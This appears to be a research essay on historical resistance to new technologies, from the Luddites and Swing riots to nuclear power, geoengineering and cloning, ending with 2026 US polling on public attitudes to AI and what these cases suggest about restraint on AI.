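Many historians doubt that machines were the main cause of the attacks. Binfield puts more weight on hunger and lost trade. Britain's wartime restrictions on commerce, the Orders in Council, had cut off foreign markets, and the United States had closed its ports to British ships in response. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so food prices rose as wages fell. Luddism faded after the government repealed the Orders, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions. Binfield concludes that the machines cannot have been the primary cause, since they were still there. The inference is reasonable, but the government was also using soldiers and spies against the Luddites, which could have ended the attacks even if the workers were still as angry.

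The historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers scattered across many villages could hardly organise a large strike, but they could destroy their employers' property. In a declaration of 1 January 1812, which the Marxists Internet Archive reproduces as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, the knitters claimed that a royal charter gave them the legal right to break frames that made fraudulent goods. If machine-breaking was a way to bargain, the number of broken machines partly reflects how well the tactic worked, so it is a poor measure of how many jobs the machines threatened.

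Roberts finds that this interpretation fits the town of Nottingham better than the villages, where most of the attacks happened and trade unions mattered little. Village knitters had long relied on several small sources of support. These were shrinking because of low poor relief and enclosure, in which landowners turned common land into private property. The knitters had made the same complaints about their trade before 1811, but by then they had less to fall back on.

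Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian, said in Acumen's interview *We have been here before* that the opponents of machinery "achieved nothing". This is roughly true of mechanisation as a whole, but employers were more willing to raise pay than to give up machines, and the knitters won back their old prices for a summer. In Derbyshire, hosiers gave in just over a week after the attacks began, and Roberts thinks this is why the violence there hardly spread beyond the villages near Nottinghamshire.

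### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Better evidence that machines caused unrest comes from farming. Threshing loosens grain from its husks. Farm labourers used to do it by hand through the winter, when there was little other work, and it provided up to half of their income in those months. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. From August 1830, labourers and village craftsmen rioted across 45 counties in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. They carried out more than 3,000 acts of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities, and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army eventually restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

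In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to see whether the riots were more common where there were more machines. This is the closest available study to a dose-response test, which checks whether more of a cause produces more of an effect. To locate the machines, they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was for sale or a manufacturer was listing customers. They added machines from government surveys of agriculture, and took their data on the riots from a historical society's database of court records and newspaper reports.

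Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others. This difference does not prove that machines caused riots, because some other feature of a parish might have attracted both. The comparison could also understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble. After adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, the ratio of men to women and the distance from the first riot, Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with nearly 0.4 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

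They used differences in soil to isolate the effect of the machines on riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. With the same adjustments, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through the machines, dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 additional riots per machine. Comparing parishes within the same region raises this estimate to 6.6.

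The method fails if heavy soil discouraged riots for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth checked whether parishes with heavy soil differed from others in poor relief, population density, types of work or the share of land under cereals, and found no clear differences. Heavy soil was also unrelated to unrest before 1830, but this last check is weak because their records contain only 0.067 incidents per parish over more than 70 years before then.

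The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is probably too high if applied to all the machines that existed. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had published advertisements mentioning one. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect falls to about 0.7 riots per machine. This correction is rough, but even the lower figure is large for one machine.

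Machines were still only part of the cause. About nine in ten rioting parishes had no machine on record. Many of these probably had one that nobody advertised, but riots also spread from place to place, and were more common near the Kent village of Elham, where they began. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed.

Machines were more strongly linked to riots where workers had fewer other ways to support themselves. Caprettini and Voth found that the link was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to one of 15 manufacturing centres (within about 74 kilometres), presumably because labourers there could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These results are suggestive, because the soil method was too imprecise to use on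 half of the parishes at a time.

Nearly 95% of parishes had no recorded machine and fewer than 1% had more than one, so the study mostly compares parishes with and without machines. It cannot show whether ten times as much displacement would cause ten times as many riots. The variation in how much each labourer lost is more informative. Machines led to more riots in remote parishes without common land, where they could take away much of a family's income for the winter, than near factory towns, where a displaced labourer could look for another job.

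The riots may also have slowed the adoption of machines, even though the army defeated the rioters. An earlier discussion paper with the same title, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting were slower for decades in places that had riots. The published article does not repeat this claim, so it deserves less weight than the other results.

### Why governments changed sides

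Earlier governments had often taken the workers' side. Frey and Rahbari note that many European cities banned automatic looms in the seventeenth century because they feared unrest. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), Frey argues that this was normal for most of history, and that Britain was the first country whose governments consistently sided with inventors. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly model rulers who block technology to stay in power, but the rulers Frey describes mainly fear workers who have lost their jobs.

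FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* (2020), a review of the book, gives two reasons for the change. Merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines had gained influence in Parliament. Britain was also competing with other powers for trade and empire, which convinced the rest of the elite that holding back technology would leave the country vulnerable. The benefits of machinery had come to matter more than the danger of riots. Parliament introduced the death penalty for destroying machinery as early as 1769.

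The events of 1811 and 1812 support part of this account. According to Randall, the British government was already seriously afraid of a revolution, and it was fighting a major war. It had good reason to calm the workers by restricting machines, but it sent troops against them instead. However, European states had been rivals for centuries, even while their cities were banning looms, so rivalry alone cannot explain why Britain changed when it did. Austria also fought Napoleon, yet its rulers continued to obstruct factories. The influence of manufacturers in Parliament explains this difference better.

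Predictions about later technologies depend on whether foreign rivalry or political influence decided the outcome. If it was foreign rivalry, workers should expect to lose whenever their country has a strong competitor, but if it was political influence, they might do much better once they can vote.

The total gain from mechanisation did little to reduce resistance at the time, because most workers did not share in it. Frey (2019) writes in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* that output per worker grew by 46% between 1770 and 1840 while average real wages stagnated. Later generations became far richer, but the Luddites could not have known that, and most would not have lived to benefit.

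Frey also expects workers to resist machines that replace them and welcome those that help them do more. Power looms replaced weavers, who rioted against them, while the telescope replaced nobody. *Book review: The Technology Trap* objects that it is hard to tell the two kinds apart in advance. A machine that makes workers more productive begins to replace them once customers have as much of the product as they want. Knitters, for example, accepted the wide knitting frame for making pantaloons but smashed it when hosiers used it to make stockings.

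### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

The British government defended machines against workers at home and also tried to stop foreign competitors from getting them. According to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973), Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. The laws covered metalworking, clocks, glass, pottery and mining as well as textiles. A law of 1749 made it a crime to entice workers in any British or Irish industry to emigrate. In Ireland, from 1785, anyone who enticed a textile worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

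Foreigners still wanted the technology and were willing to pay for it. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers and their agents visited English workshops and lured workers away with high wages. In 1788, Pennsylvania awarded £100 to John Hague, who had built textile machinery there. Samuel Slater read about the award in a newspaper and decided to leave Derbyshire for America, where he helped found the cotton industry in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, an American visitor, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810–1811.

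Customs officers could search a ship for machines but could not easily tell what a passenger knew. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, got out of England with his cutlery tools by swearing a false oath. He later wrote to his mother that customs officers in Boston had laughed when he justified the oath with a line from a satirical poem.

Skilled people were also more useful to foreign manufacturers than machines alone. A spinning mule, then one of the most advanced spinning machines, reached Philadelphia in 1783, but a local machine-builder failed to assemble it. Parliament nevertheless lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843, so for almost twenty years a mechanic could legally go abroad and build a machine that might have been illegal to export. Jeremy (1977) concludes in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became increasingly contradictory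 and impossible to enforce.

Many British industrialists also opposed the bans, complaining that they lost foreign customers and that other countries would try harder to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide in *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. But some workers had reason to favour secrecy. Jeremy found that artisans resisted pressure to train foreigners because they expected it to lower their own wages.

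These cases support Erdil and Besiroglu's point that people evaded the bans, but they do not show how fast the machines would have spread without the bans. The useless spinning mule in Philadelphia suggests that keeping skilled workers at home could delay that spread somewhat. The evidence that a ban could not stop it permanently is much stronger, because foreign demand for the machines lasted for decades and a single successful emigrant could train many others.

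### Comparing the workers then and now

In the average parish in Caprettini and Voth's data, about 39% of workers were in farming in 1801, so in many places threshing machines threatened much of the winter income of perhaps a third of the workforce. The Luddites' trades employed far fewer people. In the best-known estimate for AI, Frey and Michael Osborne calculated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Advanced AI would by definition affect a larger share of jobs, and would affect them throughout the year.

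The 47% figure measures what machines might be able to do, not future job losses. It is also out of date. In 2019, Frey still thought that lower-paid workers such as cashiers and drivers were the most exposed, and treated the idea of AI replacing doctors and lawyers as anecdotal. The spread of AI coding since then suggests that highly paid office work is at least as exposed.

The Swing riots suggest that AI could meet more resistance than the number of jobs it displaces would imply. Labourers near factory towns rioted less, probably because they could move to another industry. If AI can do most jobs in most industries, displaced workers will have fewer jobs to move to. A weaker system that automates only a few occupations would still let them change industries, as most earlier machines did.

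Frey emphasises that the biggest difference from the Luddites' time is voting, which lets people who lose work punish a government without breaking machines. Even the Swing riots helped to bring about a period of institutional reform, as Caprettini and Voth note. But displaced voters may not turn against the technology. Frey and Rahbari report that Donald Trump's 2016 gains over the 2012 Republican vote were largest in places that had adopted more robots. The political response, however, focused mainly on foreign trade.

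Unions and welfare states also make the comparison less reliable. Frey credits both with helping Americans to accept mechanisation in the twentieth century, along with the spread of high schools and the many new jobs in industries such as cars and telephones. England's poor relief was under strain in 1830. Modern workers can often claim unemployment benefits, which reduce the immediate loss, though most governments designed them for people who would eventually find another job. Unions can now bargain legally, which gives workers an alternative to riots, at least while employers still need their labour.

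Office workers differ from farm labourers in ways that could make their opposition stronger or weaker. They have more money and education, and some belong to professional bodies with lobbying experience. But they are spread across many employers and cities, and Caprettini and Voth single out rapid, regionally concentrated job losses as the kind that can quickly lead to violence. Office workers also cannot easily attack the machine itself, as a knitter could by breaking a frame in the next village, because the software that replaces an accountant may run in several distant data centres at once.

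## Technologies held back by fear of harm

The Luddites and the Swing rioters fought machines that took their work. Other technologies have met strong opposition from people whose jobs were safe but who feared accidents, contamination or unforeseen effects. Such fear has sometimes stopped a technology more effectively than machine-breaking did. For example, several rich countries gave up building nuclear power stations, and a few closed stations that worked well, although coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

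### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues investigated why the public and experts disagree about risk. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked American students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business club and professional risk assessors to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including surgery, handguns and vaccination. The students and League members rated nuclear power the riskiest. The club members put it eighth, and the experts thought it much safer than the other groups did.

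The experts seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing, since their scores closely followed the number of people each item kills in a year. The public's scores were only moderately related to annual deaths, partly because many people were thinking about an exceptionally bad year. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible reactor accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and that the odds against it were about two million to one in any year. The public's error was smaller than this comparison suggests, because the 3,300 excludes later deaths from cancer.

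Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to take the risk and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on all nine. X-rays also involve radiation, but participants considered them more familiar, more voluntary and less catastrophic. Slovic and colleagues found that they could reduce the nine characteristics to two factors. In Slovic's later work, one is *dread*, which is strongest for risks that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The other is *unfamiliarity*, which is strongest for risks that are new, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

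Suppose coal plants kill 1,000 people every year, while reactors have a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. The reactors kill 100 people a year on average, so by that measure they are ten times safer. Someone who pictures the worst year compares 100,000 deaths with 1,000 and prefers coal. That preference can be reasonable. Nobody can confirm a one in 1,000 chance from a few decades of experience, and if the true chance is one in 50, the reactors kill 2,000 people a year on average. People may also reasonably think that losing a whole city is worse than losing the same number of people across a country.

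However, people respond to more than calculated risk. In a study described in Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its risk figures and did not know which technology the figures described. News coverage can also strengthen fear. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared Swedish municipalities by how much radioactive caesium the 1986 Chernobyl accident left on the ground. Areas with more fallout voted more for the Green Party, even after adjustment for earlier views on nuclear power, and opposition to nuclear power grew mainly among people who followed local media closely.

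These findings suggest that opposition depends more on how bad the worst case seems than on a technology's total effect on society. A technology can therefore frighten people more as it becomes more powerful, even if its average harm stays low.

### How nuclear power met resistance

American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. By 1985, the world had 363 working reactors, including 90 in the United States, 43 in France and 38 in Britain, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024).

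Opposition to nuclear power began almost as early as the industry. AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI might develop, has studied nuclear power as a "resisted technological temptation", a case where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Its series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, also covers geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

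In the early 1960s, local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Similar protests spread and led to national organisations such as Friends of the Earth. According to AI Impacts, these groups never defeated nuclear power in national politics, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Instead, regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists planned this or whether the regulator had no reason to care about getting plants built.

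In Germany, local opposition to a nuclear plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement that helped create the Green Party. A coalition that included the Greens decided to phase out nuclear power slowly, but Angela Merkel's government later reversed that decision. In 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. After huge protests, Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a plan to return to nuclear power.

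AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year by using more nuclear power. In its calculation, nuclear power replaces coal for a fifth of American electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, Americans would save $16 billion a year, or about 4% of what they spend on electricity. The switch would also save about 20,000 lives a year, because coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes 0.03.

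These figures are uncertain. If nuclear power replaced natural gas, it would save about 2,000 lives a year but hardly any money on generation. The $20 advantage over coal requires much lower building costs, perhaps as low as South Korea's, which are about a quarter of America's. But in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) warn that South Korea and other countries that build quickly have published little cost data that outsiders have verified.

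The German estimate is more reliable because it concerns nuclear plants that existed. Closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in electricity generation costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution killed 1,100 more people a year. The benefit, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion.

### Fear, cost and weak demand

Many energy researchers doubt that fear ended nuclear construction in the United States. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, point out that about 40% of American reactor cancellations happened before 1979. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

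Koomey and Hultman give more weight to demand and interest rates. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, it grew by about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than 23 years. Utilities usually keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Forecasters had greatly overestimated demand. In 1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016), about 500 would have been enough to generate the electricity Americans actually used.

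The utilities' own explanations mostly agree. By the end of 1982, they had cancelled 100 reactors, 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ordered. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists the reasons they gave, often several for the same reactor:

| Reason | Reactors affected |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
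| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, never as the only reason |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| State refused permission | 6 |

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island could not have caused the cancellations that came before it, but fear could still have contributed to them, because protests and stricter rules had begun years earlier. The causes also made each other worse. At 15% interest, a debt doubles in five years, so a new safety rule that delayed a plant cost its owner much more in 1980 than it would have in 1965.

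It is hard to say how much of the cost came from regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses, such as engineering services and supervision, rather than the labour, materials and equipment that went directly into the plant. An official database lists the spread of safety rules among the causes, along with rework, changing designs and low morale. Many of these problems partly resulted from the rules. But costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, and the industry had rushed into building large plants, sometimes with only a tenth of the design complete. Weak demand and expensive borrowing probably explain most of the collapse in American orders, while regulation made nuclear power less able to recover.

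A comparison of 34 countries that have built nuclear plants seems to give fear a larger role. Makarin and colleagues found that the average democracy added about one fewer reactor a year after Chernobyl, allowing for either income or each country's existing trend. The average for other countries fell by only about 0.3 reactors a year. But they count reactors when they start operating, which can be more than a decade after a utility orders them. Every American reactor that opened in the late 1980s had been ordered by 1973, so the American total would have levelled off around the end of the 1980s even without Chernobyl. The accident could still have delayed plants under construction, and *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) attributes the slowdown to longer delays in democracies.

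Makarin and colleagues' evidence on lobbying is more persuasive. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. Makarin and colleagues compared each member's votes at different times, so the result does not merely reflect which politicians the companies chose to support. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power. In Comin and Hobijn's model, legislators weigh lobbying payments against the risk of losing office. Public fear may lower that risk, which would allow an established industry to block a competitor that would otherwise be too strong to block.

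The clearest evidence that fear caused restraint comes from Germany and Italy, which closed working nuclear plants. Construction costs cannot explain those closures, because the plants were already built. AI Impacts cites an American estimate of $29 per megawatt-hour to keep an existing reactor running, compared with at least $129 for a new one.

Demand for electricity is rising again, partly because of AI. In a November 2025 analysis for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf write that AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 more gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028. Construction should recover if weak demand was the main obstacle, but if high costs and strict rules persist, the companies may mostly restart old plants or burn gas.

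### Why France built on

France imported most of its oil, so it was badly exposed to the 1973 oil crisis. The government responded with the Messmer plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, which it announced without a public or parliamentary debate. Large protests followed but achieved much less than in Germany, and France now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

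France's lack of fossil fuels probably helped nuclear power by making it more valuable to the state and leaving fewer coal and oil companies to lobby against it. Qian finds that the slowdown after Chernobyl was stronger in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

France's centralised government may also have mattered. Protesters there had to persuade the national government that had launched the programme, whereas protesters in a country like Germany or the United States can appeal to a state government. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) tested whether local opposition affects the cost and construction time of power plants more where regional governments have more autonomy, and found that the economics of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants are sensitive to decentralisation.

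French reactors also became more expensive, though no serious accident caused the increase. Rising costs therefore do not always stop construction if a government badly wants the plants, but they make it harder for private utilities, which have to raise money from investors. Costs fell when the same company built several plants of the same model, which also helped France. Later projects have fared worse, and the reactor at Flamanville ran far over budget.

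### Blocking the research

Geoengineering is the deliberate large-scale alteration of the environment to counteract climate change. The best-known proposal is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that the direct cost would be $1–10 billion a year and that the worldwide benefits would be $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Possible harms include changes in rainfall, damage to the ozone layer and unforeseen effects.

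Most climate scientists oppose solar geoengineering, and for many years they hardly discussed it in print. In 2006 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay in favour of researching it, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. But funders still rarely paid for experiments, and environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous organisations, stopped both outdoor tests that researchers attempted between 2010 and early 2023.

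Heninger concludes that preventing research can prevent deployment. Governments will not use geoengineering until someone shows that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that might show this. This opposition may be weakening. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present the technology as a possible emergency remedy, and in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

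Ethics committees also held back human challenge trials for Covid-19. A standard vaccine trial waits for enough participants to catch a disease naturally, whereas a challenge trial exposes them to it and can finish in two months. More than 38,000 people volunteered, but researchers ran the first trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts starts from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion and killed 1.1–1.4 million people over 25 months. If challenge trials had ended it two months sooner, they would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 lives, or two twenty-fifths of each total. A second method, which compares deaths before and after vaccines became available, gives only 20,000 lives saved. Both methods assume that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020. Heninger notes in the same study that preparation takes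 at least eight months, so a trial would probably not have been ready by then even if preparation had begun when the pandemic did. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a more favourable estimate that the trials could have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life.

The strict rules date from the 1970s, when Americans learned of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Congress responded in 1974 by requiring committees to review research on people. Heninger argues that these committees are too cautious because people blame them if a volunteer dies but rarely thank them if a study succeeds. Researchers also cannot appeal the committees' decisions. But the committees have approved challenge trials for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera, so Heninger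 classifies the technology as slowed rather than stopped.

### Modified crops and human cloning

Some technologies have met strong opposition although they offered less than advanced AI is expected to. American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and they now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soybean and cotton fields. European consumers and environmental groups opposed them because they feared unknown effects on health and wildlife, soon after the "mad cow" scandal damaged their trust in food regulators. The European Union approved no new genetically modified varieties between late 1998 and 2004. Three exporting countries, led by the United States, complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the delay in 2006.

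Approvals resumed, but since 2015 EU members have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half have done so. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported genetically modified soya. Europeans have therefore lost less through restraint than they might have, because they can import much of what they have chosen not to grow.

Human reproductive cloning provoked almost universal opposition. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A similar failure rate in humans would have been horrifying, and many people also objected to cloning on principle. European countries signed a treaty against it in 1998, Britain banned it in 2001, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States has no federal ban, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned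 baby there or anywhere else.

The technical barrier has been lower since 2018, when Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method. But few people want a clone, and couples who cannot conceive usually have other options, so there has never been much temptation to break the ban. In the related field of gene editing, a single scientist, He Jiankui, broke a widely shared norm. Working in China, he announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 and later went to prison.

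| Technology | Total gain | Winner's advantage | Feared harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in a large country | Small | Meltdowns, waste | France built on, US construction stalled, Germany and Italy closed their plants |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide | None, as others share the cooling | Changed rainfall, unknown effects | No deployment, very little testing |
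| Covid-19 challenge trials | Possibly over $1 trillion in the US | Perhaps billions of dollars for a vaccine maker | Death of volunteers | One trial, after vaccines were available |
| Modified crops | Moderate, mostly for farmers | Small | Harm to health and wildlife | Common in the Americas, rare in Europe |
| Reproductive cloning | Small | None | Sick children, loss of dignity | No confirmed births |

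### Restraint when there is a rival

In these cases, the total gain from a technology does not predict how much restraint it meets. Geoengineering offers the most and has met nearly complete restraint. Erdil and Besiroglu expect governments to find a very large gain hard to refuse. Geoengineering is only limited evidence against this, because the people who decide would receive only a small part of the gain. AI Impacts puts the net benefit to one large country at around $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the worldwide benefit and less than 0.1% of the American economy. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts calls uncertainty about who would gain the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

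None of the five technologies promised a decisive lead over a rival. These cases are consistent with the idea that restraint is common only without such a lead, but testing that idea would require a case with one. Vaccine makers had perhaps the strongest motive to hurry, yet they obeyed the rules. A company that defied the rules could have lost its reputation and its chance of approval, whereas rival states do not answer to a common regulator.

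*Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, includes more relevant cases. During the Cold War, the United States dropped plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences, partly because of risks and treaties. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Most states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes abandoned them.

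Restraint can therefore occur even between dangerous rivals. But many of these weapons would have added little to their owners' arsenals, since a country that can destroy all of its enemy's cities gains hardly anything from a bigger bomb. Fear was also only one of many motives. Maas finds that some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting, and only a few because of genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. The Soviet Union secretly continued to develop biological weapons after joining a treaty that banned them. States seem more willing to give up a weapon when it would not change the balance of power.

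Maas doubts that these precedents transfer easily to AI. Past projects were easier to abandon when they took many years to produce anything useful, or when a single institution controlled them. AI earns money at every stage, and many organisations develop it. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can easily recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that trains an AI model from one that updates a search engine. Partial restraint might also be inadequate, because a single sufficiently dangerous AI system could threaten everyone, whereas halving the number of reactors roughly halves the risk of an accident.

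### The problem with a list of successes

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for technologies that people had held back. Its cases can show that restraint is possible and how it works, but not how often it happens. A list of ten cases would look the same whether opponents had stopped 10 of 20 frightening technologies or 10 of 1,000. The project's cases also cannot show that fear causes restraint, because they leave out technologies that frightened people and spread anyway.

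Maas identifies a bias in the other direction, similar to the one in lists of great inventions. People forget the weapons that states cancelled, many of which left few records. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when its developers gave it up for other reasons. This could make restraint seem rarer than it was, although it is impossible to know how many cases are missing.

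A fairer test would list the technologies that experts at some past date expected to be important, then find out what happened to each. Comparing countries' responses to nuclear power comes closer to this, because it includes countries that continued using it as well as countries that stopped. But Makarin and colleagues' data cover only countries that have built a nuclear plant, which excludes Denmark and Ireland, where nuclear power is illegal.

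## How expectations of large change affect public opinion on AI

To find out whether expecting large change from AI makes people oppose it, researchers have to change what people expect and see whether their attitudes change too. Most Americans worry about AI, but their worry may not come from expecting large change, since people can also dislike a technology they consider overrated. Even if those who expect the most change dislike AI the most, something else may cause both. For example, someone who distrusts technology companies might predict mass unemployment and oppose AI because of that distrust.

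### More worry than enthusiasm

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, each with a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively. Two polls from September give a similar impression (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University, 2026; *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow, 2026). The table shows these two polls and two of the five surveys that Roser compared.

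| Pollster | Date (2026) and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac University | September, 1,202 adults | Effect of AI on their day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
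| Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

The share of people who seem enthusiastic about AI depends heavily on which answers a pollster offers. Pew included a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between harm and good, and 34% chose good.

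Worry has also grown. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021, when Pew first asked its question, and by more than five to one in 2026. But in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition and referred to AI as "computer programs", so some of the change could come from the wording.

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about the speed of AI development. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. The overall share had hardly changed since February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view. People can want AI to develop more slowly and still expect it to benefit them, so these answers are weaker evidence of dislike than the other answers.

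Quinnipiac also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned, and stricter questions produce lower totals. YouGov found that 41% were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race, even though that question covered every technology. In May and June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

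Differences in method may also explain some of the gap. YouGov surveys a panel that anyone can join, and Roser leaves out polls of this kind because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% agreed.

### Expected losses and hostility

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Americans came to expect larger losses from AI and became more negative about it. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that, in Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to do more harm than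 good in their daily lives rose by 11 percentage points, to 55%.

National totals cannot show whether expecting job losses made people hostile to AI. Hostile people may also be readier to believe predictions of job losses, and bad experiences with AI products could make people both more pessimistic and more hostile. The totals do not even show whether the people who became more worried about jobs were the ones who turned against AI.

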